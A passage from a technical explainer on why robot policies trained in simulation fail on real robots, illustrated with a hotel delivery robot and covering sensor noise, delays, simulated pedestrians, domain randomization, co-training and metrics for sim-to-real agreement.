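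The pattern of sensor errors matters as much as their size. Many simulators add independent random noise to every reading. A policy can learn to reduce this noise by averaging, which shrinks it by a factor of about three over ten readings. Real sensor noise depends on the surface, the light and the temperature, and it persists from one reading to the next. If a glass door produces the same false distance ten times in a row, the average is that same false distance.

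Newer simulators render shadows and materials realistically, but many faster ones use an idealised camera without lens flare or the skewing that real image sensors add to moving objects. Aljalbout and colleagues note that depth readings usually carry over from simulation better than colour images. A developer who switches to depth still has to test it separately on glass and dark surfaces.

### Lost messages and safety stops

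Messages in a simulator almost always arrive on time. In a hotel, a metal lift car can block the wireless signal, and some robots are programmed to slow to a halt when messages stop arriving. This fallback is sensible, but it causes motion that wasn't in the policy's training. People nearby see the robot freeze, creep or jerk. If this happens at the same time as gaps in the message numbers, the network is the likely cause.

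Safety stops create a similar mismatch. Developers commonly add them to the real robot, along with virtual walls it may not cross, but leave them out of the simulation. When a stop holds the hotel robot still, the policy may keep commanding forward motion and react as it would to a heavy load or thick carpet. If it commands more speed, the robot lurches when the stop releases, while the guest who triggered the stop is still close by. The engineer should record the state of the stop alongside the policy's commands and look for failures in the few seconds after each release.

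Simulated runs also start from tidy positions, because software can reset the scene. After a real stop, the robot has to continue from wherever it stopped, for example with its arm half extended and a bottle tilting in its gripper.

### How training finds simulator errors

Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, whether the score comes from skill or from a fault in the simulator. Suppose the training software compares 1,000 ways of grasping a bottle, each of which would work 80% of the time in reality. The simulator's estimates of these success rates have random errors averaging zero, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of the 1,000 estimates will typically be about 16 points too high, so training selects a grasp that scores about 96% in simulation but works 80% of the time in reality.

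Simplified contact physics creates many errors that a policy can exploit. In a simulator, fingertips can sink slightly into a bottle and create forces that don't exist in reality, and a policy can learn to use them to lift the bottle by one corner of its cap. An engineer can often spot this by watching the simulated video. Changing the time step or the friction slightly also helps, because a policy that relies on a simulator error will often fail after a small change that a real skill should survive.

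### Why small errors grow

A robot works in a *closed loop*: each action changes what its sensors register next, and the next action depends on those readings. This feedback corrects many errors, as it does for the robot on thick carpet, but late feedback can make them grow. Suppose the robot is 10 cm to the right of its path, and at every step the policy steers back by 1.2 times the offset x in its latest reading:

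fresh readings: x(t+1) = x(t) − 1.2 x(t)

readings one step late: x(t+1) = x(t) − 1.2 x(t−1)

With fresh readings, the offset goes from 10 cm to −2 cm to 0.4 cm and soon disappears. With late readings, it goes 10, 10, −2, −14, −12, 5, 19 cm, and the swings get wider. The same policy is stable in a simulator without delay but weaves across the corridor in the hotel.

Errors also compound when they take the robot into situations it never met in training. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step in a familiar situation and T the number of steps in a run. If the policy recovers from each mistake at once, it makes about εT mistakes per run. In the worst case, it makes a mistake at every step after the first one, and the expected number rises to about εT²/2. For ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the expected number is 0.1 with immediate recovery and about 50 in the worst case. A policy that copies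 perfect demonstrations is especially prone to compounding errors, because the demonstrations never show how to recover.

The same navigation weakness can cause different failures on different robots. In *Beyond Isolation*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the OmniNavBench benchmark to test four navigation models on simulated wheeled, four-legged and humanoid robots. On the wheeled robot, the models mostly failed by getting stuck or stopping too early. On the humanoid, 60–80% of the failures were falls. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to balance, because hesitation leaves a wheeled robot standing still but can topple a two-legged one. An engineer who sees a humanoid fall should therefore check its navigation as well as its balance controller.

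### Simulated people

People are the hardest part of a hotel to simulate, and the highest-ranked hazard there depends on them. Most simulated pedestrians follow one of two simple rules. The older one, the *social force model*, treats a walker as a particle that its goal attracts and other people repel. In a common form, the walker's velocity **v** changes as

d**v**/dt = (v₀**e** − **v**)/τ + Σ A exp(−d/B) **n**

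Here v₀ is the preferred speed, **e** the direction of the goal and τ the time the walker takes to adjust. Each neighbour at distance d pushes the walker away in direction **n**. A sets the strength of the push and B how quickly it fades with distance. If the robot counts as a neighbour, the simulated guest always gives way to it, and more strongly the closer it gets, so the formula can't represent a guest who hasn't noticed the robot.

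The other rule is *reciprocal avoidance*. The software calculates which velocities would make two walkers collide and has each make part of the correction. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) explains that the method assumes walkers do not communicate but avoid collisions in similar ways. A widely used version, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), can steer many walkers at once.

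A robot trained with simulated people who share the effort of avoiding collisions can learn to do too little itself. Suppose the hotel robot and a guest meet head-on in a corridor, and their centres must stay at least 55 cm apart to avoid contact. In simulation each moves 30 cm aside, which leaves 60 cm, and they pass. The policy learns that 30 cm is enough. A real guest reading a phone doesn't move, so the centres are only 30 cm apart and the robot hits the guest unless it corrects in time. It may well try, but it starts late because it has had little practice with people who don't step aside. This is another case of a policy exploiting a simulator error, since the simulated guest steps aside when a real one may not.

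*GROVE* (Nguyen, Shcherbyna and colleagues, 2026) reports that most pedestrian simulators also give everyone the same behaviour. Some simulators instead replay the recorded paths of real pedestrians, which are realistic, but these pedestrians can't react to the robot and will walk straight into it. Rule-driven pedestrians nearly always yield, so running the same policy with both kinds is an easy check. If the violation rates differ greatly, the simulated safety result depends mostly on the choice of crowd.

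Nguyen and colleagues' system turns a written description into a simulated crowd, including guests hurrying to an exit, which would help script the fire alarm in the hotel analysis. The researchers checked how realistic these scenes were by inspecting the paths and having a vision-language model score them. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with real evacuations.

Current research still uses the simple rules. In *RANGER*, Pang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to avoid, yield to and merge with pedestrians whose routes ORCA adjusts. ORCA also steered the robot in 60% of the training demonstrations, so in those runs the robot and the pedestrians avoided each other by the same rule. The trained policy hit a pedestrian in about 15% of 600 simulated test runs, the lowest rate among the methods compared. On a real robot, it went round a group and yielded at a doorway, but Pang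 and colleagues give only four kinds of real encounter as examples, too few to estimate how often it would fail. They leave it to future work to model how people respond to the robot's movements.

A policy may fail on the robot because the simulated people don't behave like real ones. Real hotel guests stop to read a message, turn back for a forgotten key, or walk three abreast and split up at the last moment. A child may run towards the robot or block it to see what happens. Regular guests may learn that the robot always stops and start walking straight at it, so behaviour can change after testing ends. To check the simulator's model of people, an engineer can film real encounters and measure how much of the sidestepping the person does and how much the robot does. If simulated guests do half of it and real guests a tenth, the robot was trained with people who make way for it more than real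 guests do.

OmniNavBench offers a direct test of one ordinary human action, a pause. Its simulated pedestrians walk fixed routes at about 1.0 m/s, and Sun and colleagues examined what the robot did when one of them stopped. They also recorded people steering the simulated robot by remote control. The figures are percentages of pauses:

| Who controlled the robot | Waited correctly | Came too close | Overshot | Abandoned the person |
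|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 81.8 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| OmniNav | 37.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 62.5 |
| Uni-NaVid | 29.4 | 35.3 | 5.9 | 29.4 |
| MTU3D | 25.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 62.5 |
| PoliFormer | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.7 |

Every model waited correctly less than half as often as the human operators. The two middle columns, for coming too close and overshooting, matter most for safety. Three of the models came too close less often than the operators did, mainly because they gave up and left. Abandoning a guest is poor service but seldom hurts anyone. Uni-NaVid is worrying because it came too close or overshot in 41% of pauses.

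Sun and colleagues do not state how many pauses they counted. The percentages are consistent with totals as small as 8 for OmniNav and MTU3D, 15 for PoliFormer and 17 for Uni-NaVid, against 44 for the operators. If the totals are that small, one different outcome would change OmniNav's score by more than 12 percentage points. The gap between operators and models is large enough to take seriously, but the ranking of the models is unreliable. The tests took place in simulation, so the models handle pauses badly even without a reality gap.

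### Computing time that a paused simulator hides

Agents driven by large language models can take several seconds to compute a robot's next command, while a walking policy takes a fraction of a second. Researchers are increasingly using these agents to operate robots. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that a general-purpose AI agent operated the robot in 4.5% of the robotics papers published in October 2026, up from roughly 1% at the start of the year.

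Simulated tests of these agents often stop the clock while the model computes. The simulated guest stands in mid-stride until the answer arrives, so a slow model and a fast one that choose the same action get the same score. The real corridor doesn't wait. If the hotel robot keeps rolling at 1.0 m/s until a new command arrives, it travels

1.0 m/s × 0.2 s = 0.2 m

1.0 m/s × 2 s = 2.0 m

before it even starts to react. A guest walking towards it at the same speed doubles the closing distance to 0.4 m and 4 m. The shorter delay already uses up more than a 30 cm safety margin, and the longer one covers much of a hotel lobby.

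Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *RT-Safe*, measured how much a pause can hide. Eight vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, steered a simulated robot along 36 city routes. Each model ran every route twice, once with the street frozen while it computed and once with the street in motion. In the most crowded setting, the results were:

| | Street frozen | Street in motion |
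|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it with no safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per run | 3.31 | 40.68 |
| Collisions during the robot's own moves | 3.31 | 6.38 |

Reporting only the first row would have hidden the problem. The model with the fewest collisions also changed, from Inkling with the street frozen to Anthropic's Fable with the street in motion.

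The twelvefold rise in collisions probably overstates the danger. About 84% of the real-time collisions happened while the robot was waiting for the model's answer, and real pedestrians would usually walk around a stationary machine. Collisions while the robot was moving are better evidence of the danger, and they nearly doubled. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the models' instructions differed between the two modes and encouraged shorter moves in the real-time one.

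When Xu and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort above the default, total collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0 per run, although collisions during the robot's own moves fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9. For Fable, going from medium to higher effort lengthened the average response from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds but increased progress per decision only from 1.69 to 1.88 metres.

Tests on a real robot can miss the delay. In Hickok's trials, the real arm held still while the language model computed, and the time limit counted only the steps when the arm was under active control. The median real trial took 197 seconds with the language-model agent and between 38 and 59 seconds with the learned policies. Holding still is harmless at a table with nobody nearby, but it is one of the ranked hazards in a lift doorway.

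Simulation tests can easily be changed to account for the model's computing time. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, 2025) moves the simulated world forward by the number of frames that would have passed while the model computed. At 30 frames per second, a two-second answer moves it forward 60 frames. *Reflex* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures a policy's delay on real hardware and then inserts the equivalent delay into the simulation. It covers robots that stand idle while computing and robots that continue with their previous commands. The second kind needs particular attention in a hotel, because the robot is moving based on an old picture of its surroundings.

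### A procedure for finding the cause

Diagnosis starts with a log of the robot's sensor readings, the policy's outputs, the commands that reached the motors, the measured movement, the battery voltage and the state of every safety stop, all timestamped by the same clock. A ceiling camera or another external system should record where the robot really was, because the robot's own position estimate may be part of the fault.

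The engineer then replays the logged motor commands in the simulator, starting from the same position and with the policy switched off. Since the commands are identical, any difference in movement comes from the simulated physics or motors. The *replay error* measures it:

replay error = average distance between the simulated and real positions after one second of identical commands

Comparing the simulation with the real robot works better over short stretches than over a whole run, because a heading error of just one degree puts the robot 35 cm off course by the end of a 20 m corridor. The engineer therefore resets the simulation to the robot's real position after each second and continues. Repeating the same commands several times on the real robot also helps, because it shows how much real runs differ from each other. If the simulation differs from a real run by no more than that, the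 motion model is probably good enough for this task.

Replaying both the logged motor commands and the policy's outputs in the simulator helps locate the fault. If the simulator matches the robot with the motor commands but not with the policy's outputs, the fault lies between the policy and the motor commands, in a firmware filter, a late message or a safety stop.

To check sensing, the engineer places the simulated robot at the positions recorded by the ceiling camera, generates simulated sensor readings there and feeds them to the policy. If the policy outputs a very different action than it did with the real readings, the sensors are the likely cause. The engineer can also run the opposite test on the real robot, using the ceiling camera instead of the robot's own sensors to supply the positions of the robot and the guests. If the failure disappears, sensing was at fault, and if it remains,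 the engineer should look at motion, timing or people.

The engineer can test the remaining possible causes one at a time by measuring the real friction, delay, load or battery voltage, putting that value into the simulator and running the policy again. If the simulated robot fails in the same way, that value is probably a cause, and correcting it on the real robot, such as by drying the floor or charging the battery, can confirm this. Some failures happen only when two causes are present together. Eight possible causes make 28 pairs, which are manageable to test in simulation but slow to test in a hotel corridor.

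In the earlier made-up case, the robot passes within 30 cm of a guest in 1% of simulated trials and 12% of real ones. Suppose the one-second replay error is 2 cm, about the same as the difference between two real runs, and the policy chooses nearly the same actions with real and simulated sensor readings. Motion and sensing are then unlikely causes. Adding the measured 0.2-second delay to the simulator raises the rate of close passes from 1% to 4%. Instead replacing the polite simulated guests with guests who don't step aside raises it to 9%, and making both changes raises it to 12%. The engineer has a good reason to work on the simulated guests before the delay, and not to adjust the floor friction.

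Replaying a log cannot show how guests would have moved once a changed policy steers the robot differently, because their recorded paths were responses to what the robot actually did. Finding that out requires new encounters with real people.

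## Training a policy so that it survives the move to the real robot

The reason a policy fails on the robot should guide what an engineer changes in its training. Measuring the motors more carefully, for example, won't help if the policy fails because the simulated guests are more polite than real ones. Aljalbout and colleagues separate methods that make the simulation more realistic from methods that help the policy cope with the differences that remain, and their recipe applies them in that order.

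### Measuring the real robot

*System identification* means finding the simulator settings that make the simulated robot move like the real one. The engineer replays recorded commands in the simulator, as in the diagnosis, and software adjusts friction, delay and motor strength until the simulated movement matches the real robot's. This corrects wrong values in an otherwise adequate physics model.

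Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, did this for a robot's motors using only its joint sensors. On movements not used in the fitting, their best model had an average position error of 7.54 thousandths of a radian, compared with 14.20 for a model fitted on a motor test bench, because the bench data came mostly from steady running. The team then trained a walking policy with the refined motor settings. Over 10 runs on the real robot, it travelled 46% farther and rotated off course 75% less than a policy trained with default settings. They didn't compare measuring the motors with the other methods below.

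Measurement fails when two causes produce the same recording. Pushing a box of mass m over a floor with friction μ at acceleration a takes a force

F = μmg + ma

At constant speed the second term is zero, so the recording gives only the product μm. A light box on a rough floor then looks the same as a heavy box on a smooth one. Varying the speed during the push makes it possible to tell them apart. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) presents a way to design such movements automatically.

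A realistic friction value can also make learning harder. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) describes simulated gripper pads with a friction coefficient of 100, which an earlier project had chosen. Any squeeze held the object, even with a bad grip, which contributed significantly to the reality gap. But in the first experiments, policies trained from scratch at low friction learned nothing, so the researchers compromised on a value of 2.

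### Training across many simulated worlds

In *domain randomization*, the training software draws new values for friction, mass, delay, lighting and so on for each simulated run. Let ξ be one set of values, p(ξ) the distribution they come from, and J(π, ξ) the expected return of policy π in that simulated world. Training looks for the policy

π* = arg max E over ξ ~ p(ξ) of J(π, ξ)

with the highest average return over all the worlds. The method needs no real data, and if the real building resembles some of the worlds, the policy should cope there. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, trace it from a 2017 detector that located real objects to within about 1.5 cm after training only on synthetic images. Later projects used it to turn a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand.

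The earlier hotel lobby example shows how much depends on the range. The robot drove at 1.0 m/s and had to stop 30 cm from a guest. It had trained only on dry tiles, with a friction coefficient of 0.6, so on wet tiles, where the coefficient was 0.15, it stopped about 5 cm from the guest.

Training with friction between 0.5 and 0.7 would barely help, because that range still leaves out wet tiles. The robot would stop only 6 cm away.

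If the friction range is instead 0.05 to 2.0, the robot needs just over a metre to stop at the low end. A policy that allows for this on every floor must brake 1.3 m from every guest, or drive at about 0.3 m/s to keep its stopping distance at 10 cm. Either way, the robot is slow and keeps hesitating in corridors.

A wide range can also produce a reckless policy. If the software draws friction values evenly from 0.05 to 2.0, only about 8% of runs have friction below 0.2. Suppose a fast policy scores 0 in those runs and 1 in all others, while a careful policy scores 0.9 everywhere. The fast policy averages 0.92, so training selects it even though the range includes wet tiles. *Physical AI* (2026) makes the general point that a range containing the true value helps little if training almost never samples near it.

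The developer can fix this in two simple ways. One is to make a fifth of the runs slippery, which lowers the brisk policy's average to 0.80, so the careful one scores higher. The other is to score each policy on its worst tenth of runs, where the brisk policy gets about 0.2 and the careful one still gets 0.9. Such caution is worthwhile, according to He and Xu, when the real conditions are unknown and failure is expensive, and wasteful otherwise.

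Copying a published friction range would be risky. *ODYSSEY* (2025), on a four-legged robot with an arm, uses 0.4 to 2.0, and *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) uses 0.5 to 1.2. Neither range covers the wet lobby, and neither was meant for hotel tiles. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) goes as low as 0.05, but gradually. Its ranges widen by 1% of their final width each time the simulated robot finishes a run without falling and follows its commanded speed closely enough. Otherwise, they shrink by the same amount.

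How the software draws the values matters too. Static friction, which resists the start of a slide, cannot be lower than dynamic friction, which acts during the slide. If the software draws both independently from the same range and lowers the dynamic value whenever it exceeds the static one, the two values end up equal in half of all pairs. The bicycle researchers avoid this by drawing dynamic friction first and then a static value at or above it.

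The hotel developer can measure each floor's friction coefficient, μ, by locking the robot's wheels at a known speed v and measuring the skid distance d, since μ = v²/(2gd). If the results run from 0.12 on soapy tiles to 0.8 on carpet, it is reasonable to vary μ from 0.10 to 0.9 in training, with a fifth of the runs below 0.2. A policy that cannot tell the floors apart would then brake about 80 cm from guests. For precise tasks, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends first measuring the important quantities, then randomizing what remains uncertain, and finally testing on settings kept out of training.

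A policy can succeed less often even slightly outside its training range. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, trained a simulated humanoid with ordinary randomization. It succeeded in 94.1% of 2,048 runs within the training ranges and in 89.5% when the team widened the ranges by 10%.

Randomizing a simulator's parameters, even over well-chosen ranges, varies only what the simulator can represent. Cha and colleagues therefore used small neural networks to disturb the simulated joints, redrawing the networks' random weights for every run. The disturbances depend on the robot's posture and movement, so they can imitate effects that the simulator leaves out, such as springy joints. On a laboratory floor, the real 100 kg humanoid walked about equally well whether trained with these disturbances or with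 ordinary randomization. On a gym mat 6 cm thick, it fell with every policy trained with ordinary randomization and stayed up with every policy trained with the new disturbances. The team trained only a few copies of each policy.

A developer can also randomize how simulated people behave. If real guests do a tenth of the sidestepping and simulated guests do half, the software can draw each simulated guest's share at random between zero and a half. This would address the main cause of close passes in the hotel example. The experiments in this section cover robots walking and handling objects, so they don't test whether randomizing guests works with real people.

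### Which variations help vision-language-action models

For a large model that works from camera images, a developer could randomize dozens of things. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, tested five of them in more than 10,000 real trials. A two-armed robot did five table-top jobs, such as pressing a bell and stacking bowls. For each job and training condition, the model learned from 100 simulated demonstrations and no real ones. The real tests then changed the table covering, lighting, objects, clutter and positions. Averaged over the five jobs, the success rates were:

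| What varied in simulated training | Real success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% |
| Clutter on the table | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Varying the geometry helped more than varying the appearance. Jin and colleagues suggest that varied geometry makes the model connect what it sees more closely to how it moves. A model trained only with the same table at the same height can succeed by repeating a memorised reach. For the hotel robot, this suggests varying shelf heights and camera tilt before varying the wallpaper. The ranking may depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, so it is only a starting point for another robot.

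Changing the camera position or background at every simulated step, instead of once per run, added 2 to 13 percentage points, depending on the job. More realistic rendering also helped, but going beyond a medium setting added little.

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning without varying the five factors. The model trained only to copy demonstrations succeeded in 5.6% of real trials. Reinforcement learning in simulation raised this to 33.4% when the simulation was unvaried and to 42.8% when all five factors were varied. Even then, more than half of the trials failed, and the best policy hit a block with a hammer in only 16.2% of trials.

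### Correcting the simulator and scanning the site

When the physics model leaves an effect out entirely, no choice of settings will fix it. A *learned correction* is a neural network r that predicts the simulator's error at each step:

next state = f_sim(s, a) + r(s, a)

The engineer records how the real robot moves, trains a network on the differences between real and simulated motion, uses it to correct the simulator, and retrains the policy there. In a 2019 project described by He and Xu, a learned network replaced the motor model of a four-legged robot. Policies then transferred to the real robot without any training on it, including one for getting up after a fall.

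The correction is reliable only for movements like those in the recordings. If the hotel robot's logs contain only ordinary driving, the correction may be wrong in an emergency stop, when it matters most. To collect the missing data, engineers have to make the robot stop hard on purpose, away from guests.

*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) replaces more of the simulator. It fits a learned model of the whole robot to a small batch of real data, then retrains the policy inside that model without further real runs. The paper reports competitive results on a real two-legged robot after physical changes beyond the range used in training.

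Scanning addresses differences in appearance and layout. The engineer records the site with cameras and often a laser scanner, and software turns the recording into a simulated copy. A common technique, *Gaussian splatting*, represents the scene as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs that the computer can draw from any angle. He and Xu cite a system whose policies, trained in such scenes, succeeded in 86.25% of real tasks on average, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data. A scan doesn't measure how slippery a floor is or how heavy a door feels, and it goes out of date when the hotel moves its furniture.

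### Adding real demonstrations

Developers can also mix real demonstrations into the simulated ones, which is called *co-training*. If α is the chance of drawing a training example from simulation, the policy minimises

L = α L_sim + (1 − α) L_real

where each L measures how far the policy's actions are from the demonstrated ones. The cost is the time of the people who steer the robot through the demonstrations.

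Dong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSim*, compared scans, disturbed demonstrations and real data in over 400 real trials. A humanoid had to lift an object out of a deep bin and put it into one of two neighbouring bins. In the disturbed demonstrations, the simulated object jumped to a new place just before the grasp, so the data included recoveries. The researchers trained two kinds of policy: ACT, a smaller imitation network, and π0, a vision-language-action model with extensive earlier training. Each policy faced the same 20 starting arrangements and had up to three attempts at each:

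| Training data | ACT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic simulation | 5% | 55% |
| With disturbances | 15% | 70% |
| With disturbances and scan | 25% | 75% |
| 35 real demonstrations only | 60% | 70% |
| 35 real demonstrations, disturbances and scan | 80% | 95% |

Each trial is worth five percentage points, so the scan's apparent benefit for π0 in simulation-only training is a single trial. Real data had a much larger effect on ACT, adding eleven successes out of 20. In a separate test, a person moved the object while the robot was reaching for it. The π0 policy trained with real data and disturbances succeeded at the first attempt in 60% of trials, compared with 25% when it was trained without the disturbances. Adding the scan made no difference in this test. The result is useful evidence for hotels, where a guest may well move the tray as the arm approaches, but it comes from one task on one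 robot.

Other studies favour mixing simulated and real data. *Physical AI* cites one in which adding simulated data to real data improved the real-world performance of a robot arm and a humanoid by 38% on average. In a study of pushing objects, adding simulated data raised success two- to sevenfold when real data were scarce. The gains levelled off unless the real dataset grew too, and mixing the two worked better than training in simulation first and on real data afterwards.

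*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, reports that real demonstrations may be unnecessary for some tasks. Ai2's researchers generated 1.7 million simulated demonstrations in varied rooms, with heavy randomization. Their main model, MolmoBot, succeeded in 79.2% of 120 real pick-and-place trials in four settings. π0.5, a leading model trained on large amounts of real data, succeeded in 39.2%.

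The design of the model must account for much of the difference, along with the simulated data that the researchers credit. They trained a model with the design of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on that data, and it scored 46.5%. That beat π0 trained on real data, so the simulated data did help. But MolmoBot learned from the same simulated data and scored 33 points higher.

The results were much weaker on doors. A version of MolmoBot trained only to open them succeeded in 77.7% of simulated trials, but in the real world it grasped the handle in 4 of 9 trials and opened the door in 2. Hardware faults affected those trials, so the gap may overstate the policy's weakness. The researchers simulated only rigid and hinged objects, which excludes soft items such as towels. They say reliable deployment may still require data from the place where the robot will work.

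### Hidden information and adapting while moving

A simulator has complete information about its world, including the exact friction of the floor and the position of a guest behind a corner. In *teacher–student training*, as Shi describes it in *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a teacher policy first learns with this information, and a student policy then learns to copy the teacher using only what the real robot's sensors provide. Learning is easier for the teacher, and the student often succeeds by inferring the missing facts from the robot's recent movement.

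The method can fail when the teacher acts on information that the student cannot infer from its sensors. Suppose the teacher drives quickly round a blind corner whenever the far side is empty, which is the case in 95 of 100 simulated runs. The student sees the same wall every time, so it learns that driving quickly is nearly always right. A developer can avoid this by withholding the positions of people behind corners from the teacher as well.

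An *adaptive policy* estimates conditions such as friction during operation and adjusts its behaviour. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (Iannotta, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared this with plain randomization on a real arm that pushed boxes across a table. The tests used three surfaces and four boxes, with 60 runs per test. Plain randomization brought the box to within 3 cm of its target in about 69% of runs, and the best adaptive method did so in about 78%. When the boxes' weight was also off-centre, the figures fell to 32% and 48%.

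The best version of the estimator learned to predict how the box would move next, while a version that learned to output the actual friction and mass hardly improved on plain randomization.

A policy can adapt only after it has some experience of the new conditions, and a braking robot may not have time to get it. Steady rolling reveals little about how slippery the floor is. If the hotel robot leaves the carpet at 1.0 m/s and needs half a second of skidding to recognise wet tiles, it will travel up to half a metre before it does so. A short test brake at the edge of the lobby, with nobody close, would give it this information earlier.

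### Driving more slowly

The simplest method, limiting the robot's speed at first, needs no retraining. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend it because slow movement reduces the effect of errors in the physics model, motor delays and sensor noise. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so halving the speed makes up for a fourfold loss of friction. At 0.5 m/s, the hotel robot stops within 9 cm on wet tiles, the same distance it needs on dry tiles at 1.0 m/s. Halving the speed also halves the distance the robot covers during a delay.

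At the lower speed, the robot takes 80 seconds instead of 40 to cross a 40 m lobby. The developer can limit the delay by using the map to slow the robot only on tiles. A lower speed does little for a robot that grips a bottle badly, and it doesn't stop a two-legged robot from falling.

### Laboratory success and safety at work

Most of these experiments count completed tasks in laboratories, which is a poor measure of safety. In the HyperSim trials, minor collisions with the walls of the bin were a main reason for failed first attempts, but a run still counted as a success if a later attempt worked. By that rule, a run could count as a success even if the arm hit and injured a guest's hand on the first attempt.

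The research also lacks independent replication. A review by He and Xu examined one main claim from each of 185 papers on transfer in robot learning, including transfer between tasks and between robots. In 145 papers the comparison isolated what was being transferred, but only 15 of those reported how much the results varied. The review found no independent replication that met its definition.

None of the comparisons described here took place in a working warehouse, on a pavement or in a hotel. GXO's count of totes moved by Digit comes from a working warehouse, but it doesn't compare training methods. A hotel group could learn which method makes a delivery robot safer by running two differently trained versions in the same corridors, with staff playing the guests at first, and counting close passes as well as deliveries.

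## Checking whether simulator results predict real behaviour

Developers usually compare versions of a policy in simulation before trying them in real corridors. This makes sense only if the simulated results predict the real ones, which they check by running the same policies in both settings and comparing the scores.

Checking a simulator means testing separately whether it ranks the policies correctly, predicts the right success rate and predicts the right violation rate. A developer choosing the better of two versions needs only the correct ranking. A hotel manager who wants to know how many deliveries will fail needs the success rate. Anyone judging whether the robot is safe near guests needs the violation rate, which only one of the 2026 studies described here checked.

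### Measuring the agreement

Suppose the hotel developer runs four versions of the delivery policy many times, both in the simulator and in a real corridor with staff playing the guests. Close passes are again those within 30 cm of a person, and the numbers are invented:

| Version | Success, simulated | Success, real | Close passes, simulated | Close passes, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 1% | 12% |
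| B | 80% | 74% | 2% | 4% |
| C | 70% | 50% | 2% | 10% |
| D | 60% | 46% | 1% | 2% |

The *sim-to-real correlation coefficient* is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the simulated scores S and the real scores R:

r = Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √( Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)² × Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² )

The Pearson correlation, r, is 1 if the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and 0 if there is no straight-line trend. The simulated success scores differ from their average of 75 by 15, 5, −5 and −15, and the real ones differ from their average of 60 by 10, 14, −10 and −14. This gives r = 480 / √(500 × 592) = 0.88.

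*Mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) measures how costly the ordering mistakes are. It comes from SIMPLER, a simulator built to rank policies trained on real data. For each policy i, the developer looks for policies j that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, takes the largest real gap among them, and averages the results over all N policies:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × [1 if the simulator misorders i and j, otherwise 0]

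The simulator ranks only A and B in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 0.04. A and B therefore contribute 0.04 each, C and D contribute nothing, and MMRV is 0.08 / 4 = 0.02. If the hotel chooses A based on the simulator results, its real success rate will be four percentage points lower than with B. If B's real success rate were 94%, the difference would be 24 points and MMRV would be 0.12.

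Neither r nor MMRV detects a simulator that is wrong by the same amount for every policy. Subtracting 30 points from each simulated success rate would leave both unchanged. The developer therefore also needs the average error, which here is (20 + 6 + 20 + 14) / 4 = 15 points.

The correlation between simulated and real results is exactly zero for close passes, even though the other figures, a correlation of 0.88 and a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.02, would look good in a research paper. A and D look equally safe in simulation, but in the corridor A comes too close six times as often as D.

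### Right order, wrong success rates

Hickok ran five policies on 45 table-top layouts, first in the digital twin of the low-cost arm and then on the arm itself. The real room was new to all five, and none had been trained on real data from that setup. One policy was an agent that combined a large language model with Galaxea 0.5, a learned policy that did the grasping.

| Policy | Simulated successes (of 45) | Real successes (of 45) | Gap in points |
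|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent | 38 | 29 | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 | 24 | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 | 11 | 31 |
| π0.5 | 22 | 8 | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 | 7 | 9 |

The twin ranks the policies in the same order as the real trials, so MMRV is zero. But the last two policies differ by only one success in the real trials, and Hickok's 95% confidence interval for MMRV extends to 0.169, which would mean some serious ranking errors. The result is good evidence that the twin can separate strong policies from weak ones, but not that it can separate policies with similar success rates.

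The simulated success rates are 9 to 31 points higher than the real ones, and no single correction fixes them all. Subtracting the average excess of 21 points from every score would put MolmoAct2 at 4%, when its real rate was 16%, and GR00T at 35%, when its real rate was 24%.

Hickok suggests treating simulated success as an upper limit on real success. This held for all five policies, but it is unsafe as a general rule. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that builds a simulated scene from a video of a real one. Over seven tasks and up to five policies per task, the average correlation between simulated and real results was 0.911, and the average MMRV was 0.018. Yet on a dish-stacking task, the policy π0 succeeded in 34% of simulated trials and 100% of real ones.

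On four simpler tasks, which the policies attempted without extra training, simulated and real success rates differed by about 9 percentage points on average. On three harder tasks, which the policies attempted after further training on real demonstrations, the average difference was about 36 points, and the simulated rate was nearly always too low. The correlations between simulated and real success rates were around 0.9 in both groups. In the harder group, however, each correlation rests on only three policies, and with so few, unrelated scores would give a correlation above 0.9 about one time in seven.

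The direction of the error seems to depend on where a policy's training data came from. Ranawaka and colleagues also trained versions of π0.5 on simulated demonstrations alone, and tested both kinds in both worlds, with 25 trials for each figure:

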